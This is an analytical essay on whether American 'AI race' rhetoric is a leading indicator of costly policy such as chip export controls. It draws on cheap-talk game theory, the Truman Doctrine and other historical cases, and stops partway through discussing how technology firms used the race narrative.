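# Race rhetoric as a leading indicator of costly AI policy

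## What does it mean to call race rhetoric a leading indicator?

Race rhetoric is public talk, in speeches, essays, reports and testimony, that presents artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between states which one side must win. Much of it is American and concerns China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the rhetoric to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. A typical example is a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took it out in January 2025, the day after he attended Trump's inauguration.

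Race rhetoric commits a government to nothing. Costly policy is government action that spends money, gives up trade or is legally binding. In the CHIPS Act of 2022, for example, Congress appropriated more than $50 billion over six years for chip research and manufacturing in the United States, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

A leading indicator is an observation that tends to come before an event and improves forecasts of it. Some analysts see race rhetoric as a leading indicator of costly AI policy because the public argument for a policy gives a rival government earlier warning than the policy does. They argue that once money is being spent, it is late to respond. Others think that until such a policy appears, the rival should discount speeches, which are easy to make, and watch budgets and laws.

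Writing about both China and the United States often gives more weight to what governments do than to what they say. Transformer, asking whether China is really racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most intellectual work about as well as people), considers it significant that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise its computing power. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but infer that the United States has not consistently been racing, because his government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China. History offers some support for watching what governments do. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a forum post, cites nuclear weapons and the space race as cases in which American action prompted a response from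 rivals.

Yet Rendall and colleagues also think that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* tells the heads of AI companies more bluntly that China might act pre-emptively if it takes the threat of Western domination through AI seriously. So the same people can judge one country by its actions and still expect the other to respond to talk.

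### The argument in premises

The case for reacting to talk has five steps.

1. Costly AI policy needs support at home, from legislators, officials, firms and to some extent voters.
2. Public argument helps to build that support.
3. A rival can see the argument earlier than it can see the policy.
4. Preparing for the policy takes a long time, longer than the notice that the policy itself gives.
5. So a rational rival reacts to the argument and does not wait for the policy.

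Reacting may just mean taking a precaution before the policy is certain, such as stockpiling chips or funding domestic suppliers.

The fifth step does not follow from the other four. All four could be true of a country whose politicians had talked about the race every week for ten years, where one more speech would give no new information about whether a policy was coming. The argument also needs race talk to be more frequent, or different in kind, when a policy is on its way, and it needs preparing for a policy that never comes to harm the rival less than being caught unprepared. Someone who doubts either claim can accept every numbered premise and still advise waiting.

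### Chips, megaprojects and who decides

Chip controls are one of the two kinds of costly policy that matter most here. They are export rules that restrict a rival's access to advanced AI chips, the equipment for making them, or rented computing power. The American rule of November 2026 is a recent example of restricting rented computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

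A megaproject is a very large programme to build AI or its infrastructure, and either companies or the state can pay for it. American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. A state megaproject would look more like the programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed in 2024. It would aim to build AGI and be modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The source of the money matters because a state programme would need legislators to vote for the funding, while companies are building data centres whatever politicians say.

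Chips attract so much of this attention because AI runs on them. AI systems process vast amounts of data, and anyone without advanced processors and memory must train and run them more slowly or on a smaller scale. The President can restrict chip exports under a 2018 law that gives standing authority to control goods with both civilian and military uses (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls and chairs a process that includes other departments, such as Defense. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes two of the bureau's tools. One is a list of foreign firms that nobody may supply with certain goods without a licence. The other is a rule that lets Washington stop foreign factories from selling chips made with American technology, software or equipment.

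This process is a problem for the first premise. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts export controls from the ordinary procedure for federal rules, including the duty to invite public comment first. The President must notify one committee in each chamber of Congress in advance, but neither has to agree. A chip control can therefore become law with the support of few people, and they may not even work at the agency that issues it. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule.

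The same case also supports the fourth premise. The bureau announced the rule on 15 November, filed it the next day and put it into force on the 19th, with public comment to follow. Data centres already serving Chinese companies got 90 days to obtain a licence, which is far too short a time to build a chip industry. Beijing's 2014 industrial policy allowed sixteen years, until 2030, to build a world-leading one, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the 2014 date also counts against the premise, because China had set out to free itself from foreign chips three years before the American talk of an AI race began. At least part of its preparation therefore cannot be a reaction to that talk.

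The first premise fits much better where a control goes through Congress. In early December 2026, congressional leaders wanted to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, including one that would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, as the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Scott had just signalled his support for the first time, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Support was plainly the bottleneck here, and a foreign embassy could follow it in the newspapers. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that China had already protested in July, when the measures were only on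 their way into the bill. But that protest was also just talk, and it responded to proposed legislation, which is much more specific than a speech about winning.

### Warning, and what kind of warning

Economists classify indicators by when they appear relative to an event. A leading indicator appears before the event, a coincident indicator appears while it is under way and so gives little or no warning, and a lagging indicator appears afterwards. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* was a coincident indicator of the November 2026 rule, because officials had already decided to act and were settling the text. Customs figures are a lagging indicator. The United States tightened its controls on chip-making equipment in October 2022, and its exports of such equipment to China fell from $5.1 billion that year to $4.2 billion in 2024. Anyone who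 waited for those figures before preparing for the controls would have been years late.

Whether an indicator counts as leading depends partly on who is using it. Its lead time is the time between the indicator and the policy it is taken to predict, and how much lead time is useful depends on what the observer has to do. A few days' notice may be enough for a trader who needs to bring a shipment forward, but it is far too little for a ministry planning a chip factory. The argument's fourth premise is about slow preparation, so the argument requires race rhetoric to appear a year or more before the policy.

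Some documents are hard to classify as either rhetoric or policy because they contain both. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The Congressional Research Service also counts the plan among the actions that loosened chip controls, because it promoted exports of American AI technology. When rhetoric and policy appear in the same document, the rhetoric gives no advance warning of the policy.

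Race rhetoric could predict policy without causing it. Officials might first settle on a strategy, then both give speeches about it and write rules to carry it out. The speeches would predict the rules, but the strategy would have caused both. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) observed in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, an early paper on the dangers of such rhetoric, that it "also reflects real shifts in strategy".

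Others claim that race rhetoric helps cause the policy. Contributors to a 2026 essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School object to treating AI as a contest for supremacy and, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, warn that this picture is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. If they are right, persuading people to talk differently could prevent some of the policy, but if the rhetoric is only a sign of the policy, as in the van comparison, changing it would only hide the warning.

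A rival country can mostly forecast AI policy without settling whether race rhetoric reveals plans or builds support for them, but the answer affects whom it should listen to. If speeches only reveal plans, the speakers who matter are those close to the decision and an outsider's essay has no predictive value, but if public argument builds support, outsiders may matter a great deal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in a widely read 2024 essay for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy to beat China. He had no authority to order any of it, so his essay is worth a foreign analyst's time mainly if public argument does build support.

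A cause can also fail to predict its effect. Fires need oxygen, but nobody forecasts fires by measuring oxygen, because it is always there. Race rhetoric could likewise be necessary for every chip control and still be useless as a warning if officials in Washington used it all the time.

### Four tests

The first test is whether the rhetoric came before the policy, and early enough to be useful. Applying it requires dates and some care about which rhetoric counts. A speech defending a rule that officials have already drafted may come before the rule is published and still be a coincident indicator.

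Testing the indicator also means counting how often similar rhetoric was not followed by such a policy. Forecasters use both a hit rate and a false alarm rate. The hit rate is the share of policies that the indicator preceded. The false alarm rate is the share of periods without such a policy in which the indicator appeared anyway. Both need a time limit fixed in advance, because without one the prediction could never be shown to be wrong.

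A third test is whether the words added anything to what the rival already knew. The United States tightened some chip control on China in 2020 and in every year from 2022 to 2026. Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a clear long-term trend since October 2022, though with "fits and starts." An analyst who read no speeches and forecast each January that controls would tighten again within the year would have done very well. Rhetoric has to improve on that forecast, for instance by helping to predict the timing or target of the next control, or the first big one in October 2022, when there was less of a trend to follow.

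The last test is whether a listener could have predicted the direction of policy from the rhetoric, or only its subject. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American officials and AI firms use the contest with China to argue for light regulation at home. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and to spare developers European-style rules. On chips, the same premise is used to support two opposite policies. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wants tighter export controls so that China does not get powerful AI first. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, argued that America wins when the world runs on American technology, and preferred Chinese AI systems to run on American chips. A foreign ministry that heard only "we must win" would have learned that chips were on the agenda, but not whether to expect a ban or a sales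 drive. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it is an "open secret" in Washington that one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Her remark strongly supports the second premise, but it also suggests that the rhetoric is a poor predictor, because a listener can't infer what will pass from a phrase that helps to pass anything.

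### Why looking back from policies misleads

Searching the years before a well-known policy for speeches that pointed towards it is the natural way to study the question, but it measures only the hit rate and leaves out false alarms. The search nearly always finds such speeches, yet because it starts from policies that happened, it cannot find speeches that led nowhere.

Suppose race rhetoric was prominent in thirty-six of the forty quarters in a decade, and a major new chip control followed five of those thirty-six within the time limit.

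| | A major control followed | No major control followed |
|---|---|---|
| Race rhetoric prominent | 5 | 31 |
| Race rhetoric absent | 0 | 4 |

A historian who works backwards from the five controls finds prominent race rhetoric before every one, a hit rate of 100 per cent. But the rhetoric was also prominent in 31 of the 35 quarters that no control followed, a false alarm rate of 89 per cent. Someone who knew only that controls follow one quarter in eight would put the chance of a control at 12.5 per cent. Knowing that the rhetoric was prominent would raise that estimate by about 1.4 percentage points, to 5 in 36, or just under 14 per cent.

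Now suppose that a narrower kind of statement, such as one in which an official with power over export rules names a class of chips, appeared in eight quarters, and that a control followed in four of them. Its hit rate is lower, at 80 per cent, because it preceded only four of the five controls. But it is a far better indicator, because a control followed half the time it appeared. A historian who looked only at the five controls would have ranked it below the broader kind of statement.

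Choosing the speech after the fact creates a second problem. So much race talk has accumulated since 2017 that some essay or hearing will resemble almost any later measure, and a researcher can pick the one with the best wording and the most flattering lead time. Researchers can avoid both problems by starting with the rhetoric and tracking what happened next, including cases where no policy followed or the policy went in the opposite direction. Even then, only five controls are on record, so a disagreement over whether one speech counted as a warning moves the hit rate by twenty percentage points.

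## Why would a rival believe speeches that cost nothing to make?

A speech about winning the AI race is cheap talk, meaning that it costs nothing to make and does not bind the speaker. A government with no plans for chip controls can give it as easily as one already drafting them. A rival might therefore conclude that it should learn nothing from such speeches. The best-known argument for that conclusion comes from the study of war.

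### The case for ignoring talk

James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why states with rational leaders ever fight. War is wasteful, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In his example, two states dispute $100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and the war would cost each of them $20. Fighting is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each side feels certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 will satisfy both.

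Fearon argues that two states in that position have good reason to lie about how strong they are and what they would fight for. In his model, one state decides how much to take from another, which can announce beforehand what it would go to war over. If a fierce announcement led the first state to take less, the second would make one whether or not it meant to fight. The first state knows this, so it ignores the announcement and takes what it would have taken anyway.

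States also have reasons to hide what they know. Before their war with Russia in 1904, Japanese leaders had excellent intelligence and rated Japan's chances far higher than the Russians did. Saying so would not have convinced the Russians, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan. A government preparing chip controls has a similar reason to keep quiet, because a rival who believed a warning could stockpile chips before the controls began. A government's silence before a policy is therefore as hard to interpret as its speeches.

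The remedy in Fearon's account is a costly signal, an act or commitment that a sender without the stated intention would be unwilling to make. His examples are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties and supporting troops abroad. Leaders can also make a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning. In AI policy the nearest equivalents are appropriations and export rules that reduce American firms' sales. A politician who invokes the AI race only as rhetoric will not give up billions of dollars in exports for it. By this standard, Beijing should treat everything said before such measures as uninformative.

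Anyone who discounts every statement a bluffer could also make will discount honest ones too, as one of Fearon's own examples shows. On 18 July 1914 Germany's foreign secretary predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg over Austria's plans to crush Serbia. Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but German leaders gave it little weight because Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing.

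The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to AI. It argues that hidden capabilities, and even more the difficulty of making binding agreements, add to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence. Fearon's result about announcements is less directly relevant to race rhetoric, because it concerns a threat that one adversary makes to another to get a better deal. Most American speeches about the AI race are meant to persuade other Americans, not to make offers or threats to China. Fearon also notes that cheap talk can matter in other kinds of bargaining, and that states which deal with each other repeatedly may have reputations to protect.

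### When a costless message can inform

In the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a costless message can convey more information when the sender and receiver have more similar preferences. The sender knows something the receiver does not, and the receiver's response affects them both. The sender divides the possibilities into bands and reveals only which band the truth lies in.

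In a standard version of the model, an American official knows how severe the next chip controls will be, on a scale from 0 to 100, and is warning an allied government. The ally thinks every level is equally likely and wants to prepare for exactly the right one. The official wants it to prepare for controls 10 points more severe than they will be. The ally therefore cannot believe an exact number, because the official would always add 10. But it can believe a vague warning if the official says "mild" for anything below 30 and "severe" for anything above. The ally prepares for the middle of each range, which is 15 for "mild" and 65 for "severe". If the true level is exactly 30, the official wants the ally to prepare for 40, which is 25 points from either response, and so does not care which word to use. Below 30 the official prefers to say "mild", and above 30 "severe", so the official uses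 both words honestly.

If the official's bias shrinks from 10 points to 2, as many as five bands become possible. If it grows to 25 or more, the official would say "severe" whatever the truth, and the ally would stop listening. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk*, the sender can reveal everything when sender and receiver want exactly the same response, but talk is "babbling" and has no effect when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

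Washington and Beijing both want to avoid a war or a trade collapse. But their interests are nearly opposed on whether China should be ready for the next chip control, so each should learn very little from the other's private messages about it.

### Speeches meant for someone else

A rival who overhears a message is in a different position from one the message is addressed to. Suppose an American administration is either a type that wants to ban exports of advanced chips to China, and needs votes in Congress to do so, or a type that wants to keep selling them. Either type can give a race speech, which calls for keeping the chips from China, or a trade speech, which calls for selling them.

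If Beijing believes that a ban is coming, it funds its own chip suppliers. Either type of administration then loses 3 points, because a later ban would hurt China less or because American firms would sell less. If Congress believes the race speech, it passes the ban. An administration that wants a ban gains 10 points, and the other type loses 10. The table gives each administration's payoff if its listeners believe what it says.

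| Type of administration | Speech | Only Beijing listens | Congress listens too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a ban | Race | −3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Wants a ban | Trade | 0 | 0 |
| Wants to sell | Race | −3 | −10 − 3 = −13 |
| Wants to sell | Trade | 0 | 0 |

When only Beijing listens, an administration does better with the trade speech whether it wants a ban or sales. Both types therefore give the same speech, which game theorists call pooling, and Beijing learns nothing. When Congress listens too, the administration that wants a ban gives the race speech and the one that wants sales gives the trade speech, because the other speech would lead Congress to do something the administration does not want. Beijing can then tell from the speech which type it faces, even though neither speech costs anything to make.

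A rival has more reason to believe talk it overhears than a message addressed to it, mainly because a speaker who wants to fool Beijing in public must also fool allies at home with the same words.

The example also shows when overhearing will fail. If Chinese preparation lost the administration 12 points instead of 3, that would outweigh the 10 it gains from the ban, and the administration would keep its intentions to itself. It would also have no reason to speak up if it did not need Congress, as with the November 2026 rule on remote access. Overheard speeches should therefore give better warning of chip bills and state megaprojects than of controls that the executive can impose alone, and most American chip controls so far have been executive ones.

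Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how states form impressions of each other, distinguished signals from indices. Signals get their meaning from an understanding between sender and receiver, while indices are characteristics that a state cannot manipulate to disguise its aims (Goddard 2018, *When Right Makes Might*). A speech to Congress is a signal to the legislators. To a foreign embassy it is also something like an index, since an administration can hardly seek votes in secret. The number of sponsors a bill attracts is a better index because it is harder to fake. But American politicians know that Beijing is listening, if only because it protests about bills that Congress has not yet passed. They can choose their words for both audiences, and the more they do so, the less a domestic speech differs from a message sent to China.

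How much a rival can believe also depends on the form of the talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts pure cheap talk at one end of a range and, at the other, claims that the listener can check, where the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Testimony to Congress falls somewhere between. A witness who knowingly misstates a fact risks prosecution, so a rival can put some trust in an official's account of how many licences the government has refused, but testimony that America must win carries no such risk.

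In his work on diplomatic communication, Robert Trager finds that even words addressed to an adversary can be informative. A threat may be easy to make, but it may lead the other state to arm, look for allies or break off relations. A state that cares little about the issue has no reason to run that risk, so a threat is some evidence that the state making it cares. A large demand can also be informative, because a state that insists on everything may lose a partial concession it could have had. Both kinds of statement are informative only when the speaker has something to lose from the rival's reaction. A president who wants to sell China chips, or wants its help on something else, has a good deal to lose. A candidate or an essayist usually has nothing to lose, so Beijing learns much less from what they say.

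### Judging a state by the reasons it gives

Goddard challenges the costly-signal standard by arguing that costly actions are much less clear than the theory assumes. An invasion may be a limited defence of treaty rights or the beginning of a larger conquest, and the troops look the same either way. She notes that the United States seemed to ignore large Soviet force reductions under Khrushchev and reacted more strongly to revolutionary pronouncements. Chip policy has the same ambiguity. A government that loosens its export controls may have lost interest in the race, or it may be trying to win by keeping China dependent on American chips, and the licences alone would not show which.

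Her own theory is that great powers judge a rising challenger by how it justifies its demands. They tend to accommodate a challenger that appeals to existing rules and to contain or confront one that rejects them. She argues that words can be informative because an ambitious foreign policy needs soldiers and money, and leaders have to justify raising them. Avoiding revolutionary language at home makes it harder for a government to mobilise for revolutionary aims.

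Goddard does not think this always works. It depends partly on whether the challenger's leaders can make what she calls multivocal appeals, which different audiences hear differently. Bismarck, for example, had real ties to both conservatives and German nationalists, and could reassure one group while encouraging the other. It also depends on whether the listening power is institutionally vulnerable, meaning that it believes the international rules it favours are weak and under attack. A vulnerable power hears what it hopes for in a multivocal appeal and accommodates the challenger. If it hears only defiance, it contains or confronts the challenger, even when the threat is modest. A secure power reacts less to either. When a secure power hears multivocal rhetoric, Goddard expects pooling, in which moderate and revolutionary states talk alike and their rhetoric is a poor guide to which kind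 they are.

"America must win" is an unusually multivocal slogan, since supporters of a chip ban and of a chip sales drive can both cheer it. Goddard's theory predicts that Beijing would hedge and look for better evidence if it felt secure in her sense, though it is hard to say whether it does. Dependence on American chips is certainly a weakness, but Goddard has in mind weaknesses concerning rules and norms.

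### Manchuria, 1931

Goddard's chapter on Japan comes closest to a case of overheard talk. After its war with Russia, Japan controlled a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and kept an army there to protect it. The United States largely accepted this. In 1928 the army assassinated the local warlord, hoping Tokyo would order it to occupy the territory. Japan's prime minister instead condemned the assassination and reassured foreign governments, which stayed quiet. In September 1931 the army staged an attack on the railway, blamed Chinese forces and advanced across Manchuria.

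American officials at first thought Japan might have a good case. The Nine Power Treaty of 1922 called on its signatories, including Japan and the United States, to respect China's sovereignty, but Japan also had recognised rights in Manchuria and began by claiming to defend them. Its leaders then argued that the treaty did not apply because China was no longer an organised state. Increasingly, they spoke of a new Asian order to replace the Western one.

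Goddard traces the change to domestic politics. The depression had discredited the politicians who favoured cooperation with the West, and none of them had enough standing among nationalists to appeal to both camps. Even leaders who wanted a settlement ended up using nationalist language. Washington was relying on Pacific treaties that were already under strain. Secretary of State Henry Stimson wrote in his diary that the United States had "nothing but 'scraps of paper'". In January 1932 he announced that it would not recognise changes made in violation of those treaties. The policy had little force behind it at first, but Goddard regards it as the start of a decade of containment and confrontation.

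She thinks Japan's aims in 1931 were about as limited as before and that the Americans became too certain too quickly. They overheard politicians struggling to survive at home and concluded that Japan could no longer be restrained. So the case supports her claim that states react to each other's rhetoric, but it also suggests that doing so can mislead them. Even the claim about reactions is hard to prove, because Japan's words and actions changed together. Its army was bombing Chinchow while its diplomats were revising their explanations. Some of the boldest language also came too late to explain the American decision. The foreign minister's speech calling Japan the mainstay of peace in the Far East dates from January 1933, a year after Stimson's announcement.

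### What Goddard's reviewers doubt

Krebs, Edelstein and colleagues (2020), in *Roundtable XI-14*, a set of reviews published by the diplomatic history network H-Diplo, admire the book but question how much effect rhetoric really has. David Edelstein suggests that leaders who want to avoid the burden of a confrontation will find a challenger's words reassuring because that suits them. With AI, officials could instead treat a rival's words as threatening because that suits them. A Chinese ministry that wanted subsidies for chip factories could quote American speeches to get them, and an outsider might mistake the subsidies for a response to the speeches.

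Carla Norrlof argues that great powers mostly respond to what states do. When a Prussian-backed revolt in Schleswig disturbed the existing settlement in 1848, the other powers restrained Prussia. When Denmark broke the settlement in 1863, they let Prussia fight and win. She thinks they responded differently because of who had upset the status quo, and that Bismarck's rhetoric mattered little. She also asks why anyone should give much weight to stated reasons when they are so often insincere.

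Ali Wyne thinks that Goddard's chapter on Britain and the United States covers too short a period. Goddard explains Britain's acceptance of American power by the language American leaders used between 1817 and 1823. But the transition took roughly a century and sped up between 1895 and 1905, and Wyne attributes it more to the other challenges Britain's empire faced. Michelle Murray objects that Goddard sometimes treats rhetoric as a tool that leaders use and sometimes as something that changes what kind of state they lead, without explaining how the change happens. That gap matters to a forecaster because, if rhetoric can change a state, the state could end up committed to a policy that its leaders first promoted insincerely.

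In her reply Goddard insists that listening to rhetoric "is not irrational". Behaviour can reasonably be read in several ways, and the reasons a state gives are part of the evidence leaders can use to choose between readings. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that costly actions need no interpretation. But the argument for reacting early depends on a stronger claim, that a rival should respond to words before there is any action to interpret. Goddard deliberately chose crises in which a rising power had already expanded or used force and was explaining itself. Her cases also involve established powers listening to rising ones, whereas in the AI case mostly China has to interpret the United States.

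### Speakers who gain from alarm

The greatest difficulty for AI is that many of the people who talk about the race would profit from it. In the example above, the two types of administration gave different speeches because each would have suffered if Congress had believed the other's speech. A company that sells AI to the government doesn't face that risk. If Congress is alarmed, the company may win contracts, and if Congress decides that regulation would let China win, AI developers get lighter rules. Suppose that alarm in Congress is worth 5 points to such a company and calm is worth nothing, whatever policy is coming. The company will give the race speech every time, so Beijing would learn as little from overhearing it as Fearon's state learns from a threat.

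Alexandr Wang's advertisement about the AI war would have made commercial sense for the head of an AI data company whether or not he believed it. Dario Amodei may be sincere in supporting tighter chip controls, but the controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so a foreign analyst cannot tell from his statement alone whether he is. A chipmaker that asked Congress to ban its own exports would be much more convincing, because it would be giving up revenue.

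Legislators can also work out who benefits from the speeches. If they discount the speeches accordingly, the speeches will change few votes and give little warning of policy. But if Congress is less sceptical than it should be, an exaggerated speech can still lead to a ban or a megaproject. Beijing would then need to know whether Congress believed the speaker, even if it was sure the speaker was insincere.

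## How do speeches and essays help build the support that costly policy needs?

In political science, legitimation means giving public reasons that make a policy acceptable to the people whose support it needs, such as legislators who would have to fund a state megaproject. Goddard and Krebs (2015) argued in *Rhetoric, Legitimation, and Grand Strategy* that legitimation is part of making security policy and that their field had paid it too little attention.

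Krebs argues in *Narrative and the Making of US National Security* that leaders cannot find acceptable reasons for every policy they might want, and that a state cannot keep up a policy for long if its leaders cannot justify it. Which reasons are acceptable depends on the dominant narrative, the account of the world that most people in a debate take for granted. For example, when Democrats opposed George W. Bush's plan to send more troops to Iraq in 2007, they called the Iraq war a distraction from the real War on Terror. They attacked his policy but accepted his account of the attacks of September 2001, and Krebs thinks they strengthened that account.

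Krebs acknowledges that most scholars of foreign policy doubt that narratives matter this much. Some think the meaning of events is plain to everyone, while others think the winning narrative simply reflects the interests of powerful people. If the second group is right, a foreign analyst should study those interests directly. If Krebs is right, the analyst can use public debate to work out which policies an American government could defend, though that isn't enough to predict which it will choose.

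### What an outside observer could see

The process begins when someone presents an ordinary policy question as a threat to the nation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, did this in 2018, when senators called him to testify after a scandal over the misuse of users' data. According to Transformer, he warned that the country would fall behind its Chinese competitors if Congress restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition. A foreign embassy can read such testimony the same day. But people in Washington raise many alarms, and the embassy cannot tell from the testimony alone which ones will gain support.

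Groups with different interests then adopt the same justification. Snyder's *Myths of Empire* describes this in great powers that expanded too far. Groups that wanted colonies, armaments or economic self-sufficiency traded support (logrolling) and justified the whole package as necessary for national survival. In Germany before 1914, industrialists and naval officers wanted a fleet, while landowners wanted tariffs on grain. The fleet antagonised Britain and the tariffs antagonised Russia, which let German leaders point to hostile neighbours as a reason to arm further.

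AI companies have made similar use of China in public filings. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all described AI as an international contest in their 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and cited the need to beat it as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. An analyst can count the groups that adopt this justification and note which of them usually disagree. A group's first use of it is more informative than another speech from a long-standing supporter.

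Some people who use the justification come to believe it, and believers take government posts or found institutes. Snyder finds that politicians and interest groups who invented strategic arguments for selfish reasons often came to believe them, which made it harder for their states to change course. Observers can track appointments, grants and new research centres, most of which are public, as indirect signs of belief.

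As the justification spreads, opponents find their own arguments harder to make. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined the themes of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and found that speakers presented regulation itself as Chinese. One cautioned senators against "the Chinese model approach". When Senator Bernie Sanders joined two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The sign to look for is that opponents stop disputing the threat and argue only about how to respond to it, as the Democrats did over Iraq.

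American debate about AI has not reached that point. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes a competing narrative, in which AI itself is the danger and countries should slow down together. It finds that the two narratives came into conflict in June and July 2026, and that many leading figures want to believe both. Krebs would call this an unsettled period, when several narratives are respectable. He expects presidents to have their best chance of establishing a dominant narrative at such times, if they tell a story rather than only argue for a policy. On his theory, a presidential address should matter more than an essay by someone outside government.

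Budgets and rules come at the end, when an observer can read spending requests and bills that name amounts and products.

### Truman and the cost of containment, 1947 to 1950

Thomas Christensen's *Useful Adversaries* (1996) explains why leaders may stress a threat more than they privately think it deserves. When leaders want an expensive long-term strategy against a powerful rival but voters and legislators do not see the need for it, they can give up the strategy or win support by presenting the conflict as wider and more ideological than they believe it is. If they present it that way, they may have to act accordingly and take a hard line in places they consider unimportant.

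His American case begins in February 1947, when Britain told Washington it could no longer afford to support the governments of Greece and Turkey. President Harry Truman wanted to take over this support and keep Soviet influence out of the region. But the Republicans had just won control of Congress and hoped to cut taxes and spending. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, told congressional leaders that Greece was like a rotten apple that would infect the whole barrel. Senator Arthur Vandenberg offered his support if Truman would make the case to Congress and the country in the same terms.

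On 12 March Truman asked Congress for $400 million in aid and declared that the United States must support free peoples resisting subjugation. This became known as the Truman Doctrine. Secretary of State George Marshall had found the draft too strong. Charles Bohlen, a diplomat travelling with him, later recalled that the reply from Washington was that the Senate would not pass the aid without such language. Congress approved the aid in May, about ten weeks after the speech.

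The speech also created a problem over China, where Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government was losing a civil war to the Communists. Members of Congress asked why the United States should resist communism in Greece and not in China. The administration thought Europe much more important, but Christensen argues that Truman's officials could not say so without weakening the case for the Marshall Plan, a far larger programme of aid to Western Europe. In 1948 they backed aid for Chiang as well, although they expected it to achieve little, and Congress provided about $400 million.

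That aid is some of the best evidence that rhetoric can cause policy, because officials paid for something they had not wanted when they chose their words. Logrolling could explain part of it, since the Marshall Plan needed the votes of Chiang's friends in Congress. But their demand was easier to press because Truman had already promised, in general terms, to do what they were asking.

Rearmament took much longer. Truman held the defence budget below $15 billion a year, even after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and the Communists won in China, both in 1949. Matray's *Review Essay on Curt Cardwell* recounts that on 7 April 1950 Truman formally received NSC 68, a National Security Council paper that called for an enormous increase. He asked what it would cost and kept the budget limit in place. NSC 68 was secret, so Moscow could not have treated it as a public warning.

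North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June. The United States intervened, and only then decided on what a book review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* calls a "massive expansion" of its military power. For the fiscal year that began that July, Congress eventually provided about $48 billion for defence, more than three times what Truman had first planned.

Truman's speech of March 1947 would have given a Soviet analyst good warning of aid to Greece and Turkey, but it was a much less useful sign of rearmament. An analyst who expected rearmament within a year would have been wrong in 1948 and again in 1949, and the invasion of South Korea then gave a clearer signal than any speech. But three years of rhetoric probably affected how Washington responded to the invasion. Truman treated it as part of a worldwide communist challenge rather than as a local war, and used some of the new defense money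 to strengthen American forces in Europe.

The policy towards China hardened too. In January 1950 Truman had announced that the United States would not defend Taiwan, where Chiang had taken refuge. Two days after the invasion he sent the Seventh Fleet into the strait between Taiwan and the mainland. Christensen attributes this decision partly to Truman's need for votes from Chiang's American sympathisers, and thinks the deployment made China more likely to enter the Korean War. American commanders also had military reasons to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands, so it is hard to say how much the votes mattered.

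If Christensen is right, rhetoric about a rival can harm that rival even when it was meant to build support for something else. For example, an official who talks about China to get money for American data centres may later struggle to explain why Chinese firms should be allowed to buy American chips.

### How technology firms used the race, 2017 to 2025

The evidence on AI is mostly public, because historians cannot yet read the private papers as Christensen could for Truman. *When the chips are down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology firms have used the race narrative. Lu summarised much of it in Transformer, in a history drawn from company submissions, advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony, earlier journalism and interviews with China specialists.

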